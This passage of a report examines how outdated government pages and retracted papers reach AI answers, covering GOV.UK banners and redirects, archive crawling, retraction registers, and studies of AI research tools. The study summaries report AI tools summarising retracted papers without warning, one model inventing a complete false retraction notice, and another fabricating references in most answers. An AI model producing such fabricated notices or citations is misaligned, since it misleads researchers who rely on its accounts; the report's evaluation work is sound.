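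"Frozen in time" also doesn't show whether a document is still in force, and an executive order on an old White House site may well be. GOV.UK puts a "history mode" banner on policy content published under a previous government. The banner shows who was in office, but not whether the policy continues. Among these notices, only "withdrawn" and the optional Canadian paragraph deal directly with official status.

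The standard Canadian wording and the White House notice also lack a withdrawal date, which makes them incomplete under the archivists' rule that comments be dated. GOV.UK does store a withdrawal date with each explanation.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine holds copies of web pages, has added another kind of notice, which gives fact checks or context for a page. The Internet Archive's *Fact Checks and Context for Wayback Machine Pages* (2020) gives three examples. One banner points to a review by the fact-checkers Politifact, who had rated a claim on the page "mostly false", according to Gizmodo's *Even the Wayback Machine Is Adding Fact-Checking Labels*. Another names a report on a disinformation campaign, and Latest Tech Trends News' *Internet Archive adds fact checks to explain web page takedowns* (2020) quotes the banner. The third notice is on a post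 that the publishing site Medium had removed under its Covid-19 policy.

These banners are about whether a page was reliable, not whether its rules still apply. But they include the name of whoever made each judgment, so a reader who distrusts Politifact can discount the label and still read the unaltered page. A notice reading only "this page is misleading" would give that reader no source to check.

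### The Department for Business and Trade's clean-up

In 2026, the Department for Business and Trade considered using banners on old pages and decided against them. Its *Content isn't static* (March 2026) describes how staff first reviewed pages with the department's tag on GOV.UK to confirm who owned each one and whether to update or retire it.

In April Di Tunno and Starr reported the next step, a manual audit. It looked for pages that met all of these criteria:

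- nobody had updated the page in five years;
- it had fewer than 11 views in five years;
- it was a type of content meant to give current information, such as guidance;
- it had no owner, because a predecessor department had published it and nobody had transferred it.

The audit immediately found 150 pages. That is about 0.02% of GOV.UK's 2024 total, and Di Tunno and Starr call it "a small dent".

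The criteria identify neglected pages, which may still be accurate. A page can go five years without an update because nothing it describes has changed, while a popular page with a wrong figure would pass the audit. The criteria are still a sensible first filter, since checking dates and view counts takes far less work than checking the law behind each page. They also target the kind of page that caused trouble in the charity case.

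Di Tunno and Starr reject the "withdrawn" banner for two reasons. Participants in the department's user research had skipped over such banners, and the team wanted to "guarantee" that AI systems would not pick the pages up. The first reason is an observation from practice, because they don't say how many participants there were or how many missed the banner. The second is stronger for GOV.UK, because its withdrawn pages stay in Google's results.

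The team therefore redirected the pages. Di Tunno and Starr list three destinations: the National Archives copy of the page, a GOV.UK page that better meets the user's need, or the new legislation behind the old guidance. Their example of the first is guidance on regional development agencies, which closed in 2012. There is no current version, so the archive is a reasonable choice. But redirecting an outdated fee or licence rule to the archive would show visitors the text that the department wanted to retire.

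The policy also departs from GOV.UK's usual advice. *Unpublishing, deleting and archiving* (2014) told publishers not to unpublish a document for being out of date. The current guidance still says that content should not "normally" come off the site, but allows exceptions, such as when another GOV.UK page meets the need better. That exception easily covers the second destination. The other two are harder to fit, and the department says it is reshaping its approach with the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, and The National Archives.

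The department is also testing a grey box for pages that are still current. It shows that someone has reviewed the page, that the page is up to date, and when the next review is due. Pages are to be reviewed at least every six months, and subscribers are to get a message whenever a change in regulations leads to an update. All participants so far have said that the box makes them more likely to use and trust the page. That is encouraging, but it also means a neglected box could mislead them. The example in the April post gives May 2026 as the next review. If nobody did that review, the page would still be marked as up to date, and an AI system would need to compare the review date with today's to notice the problem.

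There is little evidence yet of how the redirects have affected AI answers. When asked about this in the comments, Di Tunno gave an example from a different part of the programme, new "signposting" pages that list all the rules for one activity. Microsoft's Copilot had given the wrong answer that owners letting out a holiday home must have an energy rating of E or higher. After the signposting page appeared, it gave the more accurate answer that the requirement depends on several factors. This single comparison can't show that the page caused the improvement. The department is buying a tool to track how AI systems use its pages.

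### Whether crawlers will read the archive anyway

In an unanswered comment under the post, a reader, bobsendall, asked whether AI crawlers are kept out of the National Archives copies. The reader worried that if they aren't, the problem of "dredging up old content" would remain.

The archive describes itself as "open to all web search engines". The National Archives' *Policy on use of website and catalogue data* requires automated visitors to obey robots.txt, a file listing the areas of a website that crawlers should avoid. This rule governs how crawlers behave and does not ban AI. However, Archivarix's *UK Government Web Archive*, a directory entry for people looking for old pages, reports that the archive's server rejected Archivarix's automated checks. Failed requests from one small service are weak evidence about how the server treats Google's or OpenAI's crawlers. The reader's worry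 seems justified, and the department's "guarantee" can only apply to the original GOV.UK address.

The UK Web Archive, a separate collection, uses robots.txt to bar search engines from its archived pages, with a few exceptions. Even the exceptions may not appear in search results. *Letting search engines into the archive* (2023) reports that one site stayed out of Google's index after the archive had allowed access and asked Google to index it.

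Once an archive closes, however, someone who needs to know what the rule was in 2015 will no longer find the answer through a search engine, and an AI system asked the same question may have only the current text to work from.

### Removing or labelling

The case for removal is that government guidance exists to help people do something today. Unlike removal, a label works only if every reader and every machine takes it into account, and the person most likely to miss it is the one who doesn't know the rule has changed. Each of the department's 150 pages had at most ten views in five years, so removing them lost few readers, while a single AI answer based on one of them could mislead far more people. Labels also need upkeep, and these pages had no owner to write an explanation or repair a broken link.

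People who want to keep and label old pages have different readers in mind. Suppose a business followed official guidance in 2019 and an inspector now says that the business broke the rules. The business needs to show what the guidance said, at the address where the business found it. Such a page may have one important reader in ten years, and nobody can predict from view counts who that reader will be. Web pages are also public records. The National Archives' *How to archive a website* describes duties that go back to the Public Records Act 1958 and cover web content.

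A government deciding whether to remove its own statements may have an interest in people forgetting them. Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* documents 4,772 press releases that the US Justice Department took down in May 2026. They made up nearly the whole public archive of the US Attorney's Office in Washington and included hundreds about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Guidance for publishing on GOV.UK during a general election* limits a milder form of this risk in the UK by telling departments not to withdraw or unpublish existing pages in the pre-election period, with limited exceptions.

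A labelled page also shows people who arrive through an old link or printed address that the rule has changed. If they are silently redirected to the new page, they see the current rule but may not realise that it differs from the one they relied on. GOV.UK partly makes up for this by emailing subscribers when it unpublishes guidance, though it doesn't email them when it withdraws a page.

Both sides accept that the old text should survive somewhere, but they disagree about whether it should stay on the live site. Moving pages to an archive is therefore an attractive compromise. When the Obama White House site closed in January 2017, some of its old addresses redirected to the frozen copy, which surprised even NARA's staff, according to Route Fifty's *WhiteHouse.gov* (2017). Other addresses, including that of the climate change page, stopped working.

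Archives can also compromise by delaying publication. NARA froze the Trump administration's Covid-19 website in January 2021 but, as the Trump Library explains, held back the public copy "to avoid confusion" until 2023, after the public health crisis had ended. Until then, people looking for health advice couldn't mistake NARA's copy for current guidance. Researchers had to wait, which seems reasonable in an emergency but would be hard to justify for ordinary fee lists.

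The compromise also depends on the archive having the right copy. GOV.UK's guidance says only that the web archive "might" contain a snapshot of an unpublished page. The US Government Publishing Office started a web archive partly because federal web content "often appears or disappears without warning", but GPO's *FDLP Web Archive* (2025) gives the usual intervals between captures as three, six or twelve months. If a page changes twice between captures, the intermediate version can be lost permanently. More frequent captures solve this. The Internet Archive has 879 captures of one US vaccine safety page, enough to date each of the page's three changes. Before redirecting a page to an archive, a department should check that the archive has the final version.

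Some archives are becoming less complete because news publishers worry that AI companies will take their articles from the archived copies. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* counts 241 news sites in nine countries that bar at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. If governments also blocked these crawlers to keep old guidance out of AI answers, they would lose the independent record that makes it acceptable to remove pages from the live site.

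The web address of an archived copy usually includes the archive's name and the date of capture. An AI system that stores the address with the text can use it to identify an old copy even when extraction has removed the banner. The system still has to check another source to find out whether the text is in force.

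## How retraction notices get lost between the journal and the AI answer

A journal that retracts a paper usually leaves it online and publishes a separate retraction notice. As with an overruled court case, the text stays the same, and many people go on citing it. Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), a study of public retraction data, counted 43,683 citations to 391 of the most-cited retracted papers that were dated after the retraction. *The Lancet*'s 1998 MMR paper had 1,171 of them.

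An AI tool can warn its users about a retraction only if the news passes from the journal to a shared register, then into the tool's search index, then into the text that the search step gives the model, and finally into the answer. The news can be lost at any of these steps.

### What the journal and its partners should do

NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) sets out who should pass on what information about these notices. NISO is the US standards body for libraries and publishing, and its recommendations are voluntary.

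| Party | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Publisher | Put "RETRACTED:" before the title, watermark the PDF, publish a free notice, link the notice and the paper in both directions, and tell the databases that received the paper |
| Full-text host (a company that runs journals' websites) | Put the notice and the marked paper online together, and send both to everyone who received the original |
| Aggregator (a database or search service with records from many publishers) | Update its record of the paper promptly, add the notice, and link the two |
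| Author | Consider telling preprint servers and repositories that hold other copies |

NISO wants "RETRACTED:" in the title of a retracted paper, in English whatever the paper's language, and in any citation that a website offers for download. The warning then goes wherever the citation goes, like "rev'd" in an American legal citation. The colon distinguishes the label from a word in the original title, as in a dental paper called "Retracted Teeth". The PDF should also have the date of retraction on its first page and in a running header.

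An expression of concern is an editor's notice of possible problems in a paper. Publishers generally don't change the title or watermark the PDF for one, so a tool that looks only for "RETRACTED:" will miss it. NISO recommends giving the reason for a retraction but doesn't treat it as essential, since the law may restrict what a publisher can disclose.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, now advises against retracting only part of a paper because readers can't easily tell which parts they may still rely on. The status record therefore has one status for the whole paper, which makes it simpler than a citator's, since courts can overrule cases in part. In rare cases, such as when a court orders it, the publisher also removes the text and leaves a "tombstone" page with the title and authors.

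### Losing the status before any AI is involved

Sometimes there is no notice to pass on. NISO acknowledges that there may be no way to issue one if a journal and its publisher have both closed without handing over responsibility. *Predicting retracted research* mentions "stealth" retractions, which journals never announce.

Even when a journal publishes a retraction notice, copies of the paper saved before then still have the old title and no watermark. Crossref, which registers DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) for publishers, offers a partial remedy called Crossmark. This button, near the title on the web page and in the PDF, shows the paper's current status when clicked. It works even years after a download, but only if the publisher had already added it, so Crossref requires publishers that use Crossmark to include it on all new papers. A program that only extracts the PDF's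 text doesn't click the button, so it misses the current status.

The publisher also has to register the retraction. According to Crossref's *Registering updates*, the publisher records the link between the notice and the paper only in the notice's entry, and Crossref's software then adds it to the retracted paper's record. A database that saved the paper's record earlier has to fetch it again to pick up the change. If the paper had no Crossmark data, according to *Registering updates*, Crossref creates a minimal record that other programs can query, but nothing appears on the paper's own page unless the publisher adds the Crossmark button.

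Typing errors cause a few more losses. Tesseract Academy found 34 different values in a Crossref field that officially allows 12. One of them is "retration", attached to an Elsevier paper whose title begins with "RETRACTED". A person can see the retraction in the title, but a program searching that field for "retraction" misses it. Only 365 of 475,593 records had an invalid value. More commonly, the notice and the paper share a DOI, so a search tool can't retrieve the notice separately. This happens in about a quarter of Crossref's retraction records.

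Curators at Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, compile a database of them by hand. Crossref acquired the database in 2023 to fill gaps in what publishers report, and has since made the entries available through the same interface as the rest of its data. Of the 80,705 papers marked as retracted in Retraction Watch or Crossref's publisher data, Tesseract Academy found that 72% are marked in both. Another 20,458 are marked only in the publisher data and 1,798 only in Retraction Watch, so a tool should check both.

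Jodi Schneider's research group has shown that databases disagree about which publications have been retracted. Salami, McCumber and Schneider (2024), in *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, found discrepancies for more than one in five of 49,924 publications. A later preprint, *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, compared 11 databases and also found wide disagreement, even though it judged each database only on the publications it covers.

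Tesseract Academy's finding that four registers agree on only 19% of 137,243 items overstates the problem. About 40,000 of the items are retraction notices that OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, has wrongly flagged as retracted papers. Without them, agreement rises to roughly 27%. Europe PMC, another of the registers, covers only the life sciences, so it could not have matched the others on engineering papers.

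Of the 20,779 retracted papers checked in OpenAlex, only 22 were not flagged as retracted, but OpenAlex also wrongly flags 94.5% of the retraction notices. An AI tool that deletes everything with that flag will delete most of the documents that explain the retractions. The makers of the research assistant Elicit said in 2025 that it removes papers flagged by OpenAlex, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025).

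### From the search index into the answer

The librarian Aaron Tay tried several AI research tools on two retracted papers from 2020 and compared the results in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. One paper was a well-known study of mentorship in science that other researchers had criticised in print. The other had received one post on Retraction Watch and one short comment on the review site PubPeer, and no other journal article had mentioned it.

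The tool Undermind summarised the famous paper without a warning but correctly reported that the obscure one had been retracted. Tay traced this to the records in Undermind's reference lists, where only the obscure paper's title included "RETRACTED". Ai2 Scholar QA described the criticism and retraction of the famous paper, probably because it drew on later papers that discussed them, but gave no warning about the obscure one. The "deep research" modes of OpenAI and Gemini, which search the open web, warned about both retractions. For the obscure paper, they found the Retraction Watch post.

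Two papers are too few to measure how often each tool fails, but they show why a test on famous retractions overstates these systems' reliability. Criticism of a famous paper can make up for a missing record of its retraction status.

An AI tool can also retrieve a paper's correct retraction status and leave it out of the answer. Tay found that the assistants from scite and Primo could retrieve a record correctly marked as retracted and still summarise the paper without a warning. A badge in the list of search results doesn't help someone who reads only the answer. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a paper that SciSpace, an AI research tool, didn't flag as retracted, even though the publisher's site had a red banner and PubMed, the main index of medical papers, had a large warning.

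AI tools can also fail to mention a retraction when the user uploads the paper itself. Tay gave a retracted paper to Google's NotebookLM, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for a summary. None of them warned that the paper was retracted, even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" stamped in bold across the page. The stamp may have disappeared when software converted the PDF to text. However, Tay writes that the stamp often goes unnoticed "unless you explicitly ask", which suggests that the models sometimes received the word but left it out of the summary.

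Chauhan (2026) points out in *Dead Science Walking* that a system can't give retracted evidence less weight if the retraction is missing from the text the model receives. Tay's stamped PDF suggests that including the retraction status isn't enough. The system also needs an instruction to report the status, or a separate check that reports it.

### What models remember without a search

A model working offline can rely only on its training. Khedkar, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, reports a 2025 study in which Mike Thelwall and colleagues gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 217 papers that journals had retracted or critics had questioned. They asked it to rate each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a serious formal concern, and most of the papers got high ratings. The researchers didn't ask about retraction because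 they thought ordinary users wouldn't. When they asked whether specific claims from retracted papers were true, ChatGPT gave a broadly favourable answer almost two-thirds of the time and called a claim false in only 1% of cases.

That left open whether the model could have identified the papers as retracted if asked. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers and asked whether each paper had been retracted. Journals had retracted all the papers before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs.

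OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16%, and DeepSeek R1 12%. They labelled the other retracted papers as not retracted. Their explanations often cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the supplied text. The models seem to have searched the abstract for a notice instead of using information about the paper from their training.

All three models recognised the same 14 papers, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance, so they did remember something. But even their correct answers often gave the wrong reason for the retraction. One likely cause is their training text, where retracted papers mostly appear as ordinary evidence. Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, estimates that only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction.

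False alarms were rare. Thelwall also tested 34,070 papers that had not been retracted, and the models, when given the full text, wrongly called one retracted only 55 times in total. Nearly half of the full-text answers were missing or in an unusable format, and the 55 errors made up 0.11% of the usable ones. However, a model that always answered "no" would have made no false alarms.

This second set accidentally included three retracted papers, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full texts, the models got eight of the nine answers right. Nine answers is a small sample, but the contrast with 12–18% fits what Tay saw in Undermind and supports NISO's decision to put the warning in the title.

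Chatbots are more likely to wrongly label a paper as retracted when its author has a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots by Konradin Metze and colleagues. The 132 publications tested included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, who tops Retraction Watch's leaderboard for retractions, and sound papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also marked almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's sound papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, apparently because they judged some papers by the author's name.

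An invented retraction can look convincing. One of Thelwall's false alarms included a complete retraction notice, supposedly from a journal's editor-in-chief, alleging that a real mathematics paper contained copied text and figures. Everything in the notice except the paper's title was false. A system should therefore never write a retraction notice from a model's memory.

### Testing chatbots and research tools

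Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted papers, made up of the ten most cited and five that journals had retracted shortly before 23 May 2025. For each paper they asked five questions:

1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
2. Give relevant articles on the same topic.
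3. Summarise the paper, identified by title and authors.
4. Is it retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

| Tool | All five answers right, out of 15 papers | Paper appeared in a topic overview without a warning | Score changed when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
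| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |

The three tools at the bottom are the ones sold for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on fixed databases that aren't regularly updated from sources such as PubMed, while the general chatbots draw on more of the web. Their study didn't test this explanation, but the success of the web-searching tools in Tay's experiment is consistent with it.

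An answer that called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. The rule is strict but reasonable, because someone checking references needs to know whether the journal has retracted the paper. Many sound papers are controversial, and a reader may take the word as a reason to weigh both sides. The drawback is that a tool that made its user cautious about a paper got the same score as one that praised it.

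When the team repeated its test after three months, some replies included hedges such as "worth double-checking", which Metze called useless in practice. That seems fair if the reply leaves readers to guess, but too harsh if it sends them to the journal's page.

The first two questions have the opposite weakness, because a tool got the point whenever the retracted paper didn't appear, whether it had excluded the paper because of the retraction or failed to find it. Low numbers in the third column therefore don't prove that a tool detected the retraction.

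In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers into questions that each asked for one particular paper, in the form "Which study concludes that…?" ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the article gives both figures). Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers, according to the article's main table, and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper but made up references in 82 of its 93 answers, so ranking the models only by how few retracted papers they cited would misleadingly put it first.

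MIT Technology Review tested four research tools in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Consensus referred to 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to five, and none noted a retraction. Christian Salem, a cofounder of Consensus, said the company hadn't had "great retraction data" until recently. It then combined data from publishers, aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch, and in an August retest Consensus cited five of the papers, down from 18.

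The retest is the best evidence that much of the problem lies in the data and that companies can fix it quickly. The result is consistent with the zero for Consensus in the table above, because Labenbacher and colleagues tested the July version and also required correct answers about each retraction.

None of the models tested came out in 2026, and newer ones may well search more often and do better. The register counts from August 2026 are more worrying, because even a better model can't report a retraction that is missing from its sources.

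### Filtering out retracted papers or keeping them with a warning

Developers can remove retracted papers from the search results or keep them and attach a warning. Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant filter them out, and Tay recommends this as the default for academic tools. Labenbacher and colleagues accept either method for research tools. They lean towards a warning for general chatbots, since people may have historical or methodological reasons to ask about a retracted paper.

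The table shows both designs applied to the 1998 MMR paper and to requests like those in the tests, assuming the tool has correct retraction data.

| Request | Filtered out | Kept with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the MMR vaccine cause autism? | Works, using other studies | Works if the model doesn't count the paper as evidence |
| What did the 1998 paper report? | Fails, because the text isn't available | Works |
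| Was it retracted, and why? | Fails unless the notice stays in the index | Works |
| Which of my references are retracted? | Fails, because a missing paper may just be one the tool doesn't cover | Works |
| Give me an overview of this field | Works | Fails if the model uses the finding and drops the warning |
| Summarise this PDF | Fails, because the file never went through the search | Works only if the tool looks up the paper's DOI |

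Filtering out retracted papers is safest when someone wants to know what is true, but it doesn't remove every trace of them. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, may still include retracted data, and NISO asks publishers to consider informing those responsible for such work. The model may also have learned a retracted finding in training. Labenbacher and colleagues point out that nobody can delete it from a trained model, so they favour checking the answer after the model has written it.

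Warnings keep the record available, but someone has to make sure they reach the answer. Tay suggests giving the model the retraction notice as context and having ordinary code add "retracted" to the citation. The code will then add the label whenever the retraction is recorded, even if the model doesn't mention it.

The notice is needed because a retraction doesn't always mean the findings are wrong. A journal may retract a paper because it published the wrong version, or because the authors had already published the work elsewhere. In 2018, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a large trial of the Mediterranean diet and republished it with a corrected analysis. A filter that removes the original helps if the new version is in the index, but otherwise the trial disappears from the answer. NISO recommends that search services prioritize the republished version.

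The two designs can work together. For a question about vaccines or diets, the system can leave retracted papers out of the evidence. For a question about a specific retracted paper, it can retrieve the text and attach the retraction notice. Chauhan proposes a score for AI research systems based on the same principle. It penalises citing retracted work without a warning but doesn't penalise discussing it as history. Tay would let users switch to a "red-flag" mode that shows retracted papers with a label. But a user who doesn't know a paper is retracted has no reason to switch modes, so the system should switch automatically whenever someone names or uploads a retracted paper.

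## How dates, versions and links record what is still in force

A retracted paper usually needs one status and one date, but a fee or a statute can change many times, so a system that quotes one needs a record of which wording applied on which day. The publication date alone does not show which wording is in force. In early 2024 the £40 paper fee in the 2012 regulations was more than eleven years old and still correct. In late 2025 the newest articles on Companies House fees announced an increase that did not take effect until 1 February 2026.

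Searching by meaning doesn't separate old from new either. Most RAG systems compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and changing one figure in a sentence barely changes its embedding. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) measured the similarity of a small set of sentence pairs, on a scale where 1 means identical. Contradictory pairs averaged 0.81, and pairs that repeated the same fact averaged 0.80.

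### Two clocks

Bitemporal databases store two kinds of date for facts that change. Valid time is the period during which a statement holds in the world. For a law, this is the period in which it has legal effect (de Martim, 2026, *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*). Transaction time is when a system recorded the statement. SQL, the standard database language, has supported both since 2011.

A status record built this way needs six fields: the text, its source, the dates its validity starts and ends, the date the system recorded it, and whatever replaced it. In this invented example, a town council raises its market-stall permit fee from £30 to £45 on 1 February 2025. An AI system that answers traders' questions doesn't read the new fee list until 10 February. Its records then look like this:

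| Text | Source | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded at | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A permit costs £30" | 2023 fee list | 1 April 2023 | Open | 3 April 2023 | None known |
| "A permit costs £30" | 2023 fee list | 1 April 2023 | 1 February 2025 | 10 February 2025 | 2025 fee list |
| "A permit costs £45" | 2025 fee list | 1 February 2025 | Open | 10 February 2025 | None known |

The "valid to" date is the first day the text no longer applies, so there is no gap or overlap between the periods for the two fees. The system never overwrites an entry. On 10 February it adds a corrected entry for the £30 fee, keeps the original, and uses the correction from then on.

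A trader who asks on 5 February what a permit costs is told £30, which is wrong. No arrangement of fields can prevent this error, because the new list is not yet in the system. A trader who asks on 12 February is told £45. The second date is useful when people ask about the past.

| Question asked on 12 February | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did a permit cost on 20 January? | £30 |
| What did a permit cost on 5 February? | £45 |
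| What did the system give as the fee on 5 February? | £30 |

A system that stored only validity intervals could not answer the last question, which matters if the first trader complains. With only recording dates, it would place the increase on 10 February and wrongly give £30 as the fee on the 5th.

The system can avoid the problem by reading the new list early. If the council publishes it in January, the system can store the £45 fee then, with a start date of 1 February, and answer correctly on both days. Otherwise it can at least tell the trader when it last checked the fee list, which requires one more field.

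For laws, "valid from" can combine two dates, the date the law comes into force and the date it starts to apply. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) gives the example of a tax statute that is published and in force in October but applies only to taxable events from the following January. Someone who asks about the statute in November should be told that it is in force but does not cover a sale made that month.

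### Standards for linking one version to another

Several standards let publishers attach this kind of data to a document, but their links don't all mean that the older text has lost its force.

*PROV-O* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, is a vocabulary for provenance metadata, which is structured data on where a text came from and what has happened to it since. One of its examples is a blog post whose first version contains the typo "I was currius". The record includes that version's text, when it appeared and when it stopped being valid, ten minutes later. PROV-O can also link a quotation to its source document, so an AI answer could identify the exact version it quoted.

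Libraries and archives often use Dublin Core, a set of basic terms for describing documents. DCMI's *Is Replaced By* links a document to a newer resource that "supplants, displaces, or supersedes" it. Websites describe their pages to search engines with another vocabulary, schema.org. Its *supersededBy* property only connects terms within the vocabulary, such as the older "awards" to its replacement "award", so a council can't use it to mark an old fee list. For laws, schema.org has a separate type, *Legislation*, with links for repeals and amendments.

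Internet engineers publish their standards as numbered documents called RFCs, which never change after publication. The header of a new RFC lists any earlier ones that it "Obsoletes" or "Updates".

| Link | Runs from | Runs to | What it means for the older text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV "was revision of" | Newer version | Older version | May still be valid |
| PROV "invalidated at time" | A version | A date | No longer usable from then on |
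| Dublin Core "is replaced by" | Older document | Newer document | Superseded, with no date given |
| schema.org "legislationRepeals" | New law | Old law | Cancelled |
| schema.org "legislationAmends" | New law | Old law | Changed, usually in part |
| RFC "Obsoletes" | Newer RFC | Older RFC | Replaced |
| RFC "Updates" | Newer RFC | Older RFC | Changed or extended, so readers need both |

Most of these links run from the new document to the old one, so a program that has only the old text won't find them, just as it won't find the later ruling in the text of an overruled opinion. RFC 9110, which has set the basic rules of HTTP since 2022, obsoletes RFC 7231, but RFC 7231 has no link to it because it was published eight years earlier. The RFC Editor's catalogue therefore adds an "Obsoleted by" link to the older document's entry.

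In November 2012, before the PROV standard was final, Ralph Hodgson of the software company TopQuadrant asked on W3C's mailing list for a "superseded" link, which PROV lacks. Paul Groth suggested using the revision link, but Hodgson objected that revising a document doesn't make earlier versions invalid. NASA had several revisions of one specification for commanding vehicles in use at the same time, each valid in its own context. Lebo (2012), an editor of the standard, then pointed Hodgson to invalidation. That is closer, but PROV-O treats invalidation as the end of a thing's existence and compares it to a painting destroyed by fire. A repealed regulation still exists, so a status record should have a separate field for legal force.

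Many web pages have no version numbers. The Memento protocol, published in 2013, lets a program request a page as it was on a given date. An archive that supports the protocol returns a copy captured near that date and labels it with the time of capture.

### Legislation as it stood on a given day

Official law sites come closest to a public bitemporal record. The National Archives publishes UK law on legislation.gov.uk, where editors create a new version of a provision whenever its text changes. According to the site's *Glossary*, a version's end date is the date when a new version replaces it or it otherwise ceases to have effect. One page shows the *Compulsory Purchase (Vesting Declarations) Act 1981* as it stood on 10 August 2016, with the line "Version Superseded: 03/02/2017" above the text, so anyone quoting the page can see when that version's validity interval ended.

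The page for the *Sustainable and Secure Buildings Act 2004* has a notice that the text includes "all changes known to be in force on or before 10 August 2026". The date refers to when changes are in force (valid time), and "known" means there may be changes that the editors haven't yet recorded.

The allowance is necessary because legislation.gov.uk can lag behind the law. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives a target of three months for adding amendments to the text after they come into force, though this usually happens much sooner. Until then, a message on the page lists outstanding changes, but that list typically takes four to eight weeks to update. If an amendment takes effect soon after publication, a page can lack both the new wording and any warning about it. An AI system that copies the site once a month adds further delay. Dated views such as the 2016 page don't show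 outstanding changes.

The site's coverage also has gaps. In June 2026 it was keeping all Acts up to date, along with UK statutory instruments made since 2014 and selected older ones. It has an updated text of the 2012 Companies House regulations, but a developer could not have assumed that it would. Instruments from before 2018 that have since been fully revoked may have no historical versions, though a reader asking about the past might need them.

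EUR-Lex, the EU's law site, also offers dated versions that combine an act with its amendments. These are for reference and have no legal force. The authentic text is in the EU's Official Journal, so a system that copies a combined version exactly is still not quoting the authentic text. The date alone may not be enough to choose a version either. The UK site copied EU legislation as it stood at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020 and has since added only UK amendments, so the current text of an EU regulation can differ between the UK and EU sites.

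### What a signature proves

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for "content credentials", signed records that accompany a file. Software can use these records to check who signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since.

If the town council had signed its 2023 fee list, the AI system could confirm that "A permit costs £30" was the council's own wording. The signature would still pass that check on 12 February 2025, because the file hasn't changed, but it wouldn't show whether the fee was still in force or had been right in the first place. The council could include a planned end date when it signed, but it couldn't add notice of an unexpected repeal to copies that people had already downloaded. A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery, since many programs discard signature data when they save a file.

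### One clause, a backdated rule and a silent repeal

Most amendments change a few words. De Martim explains that an amending statute typically gives only the new wording. To reconstruct a provision as it stood in 2019, a system has to apply every earlier amendment in order. If it misses one, the error can carry into later versions.

A provision can also have two current texts. If an amendment to a UK-wide provision applies only to Wales, legislation.gov.uk keeps one version for Wales and another for the rest of the UK. A later law can also modify how a provision applies without changing its wording, which the site's *Glossary* calls a non-textual amendment. Comparing the old and new texts can't detect this kind of amendment, so a system can detect it only through a link from the later law.

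Backdated rules cause a different problem. Suppose the council decided on 10 February to charge £45 from 1 February, and the system recorded the decision the same day. The validity and recording dates would be the same as in the earlier table, but this time £30 was the right answer on 5 February because the council had not yet changed the charge. The system must also store the date of the decision to distinguish a backdated rule from one it recorded late.

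Lawyers must also decide which version governs a case. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the date of the relevant events usually decides this, with exceptions such as a newer rule that fills a gap in the old law or protects people's rights better. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes a query interface that accepts both a date of validity and a date of observation, like the two clocks in the council's record. It returns the version valid on the chosen date but leaves open "which version controls the legal answer". This seems right, because dates alone can't determine whether an exception applies.

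Sometimes a new law repeals an old one by conflicting with it, without naming it. No link records the repeal until a court or another authority recognises it. De Martim argues that a system should flag such repeals for a person to interpret rather than silently infer them. For the same reason, an open "valid to" field should mean only that the system has no recorded end date, not that the text is in force.

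### Retrieval systems that use version records

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested what dated versions add to a search. They indexed 32,436 versions of French tax articles with their start and end dates. An article keeps its number when its content changes. Article 219, for example, set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018 and at 25% from 2022, with a different rate each year in between. The test used less familiar figures, because models tend to remember the headline rates. Eleven models answered 209 questions, each about the figure that applied on a particular date.

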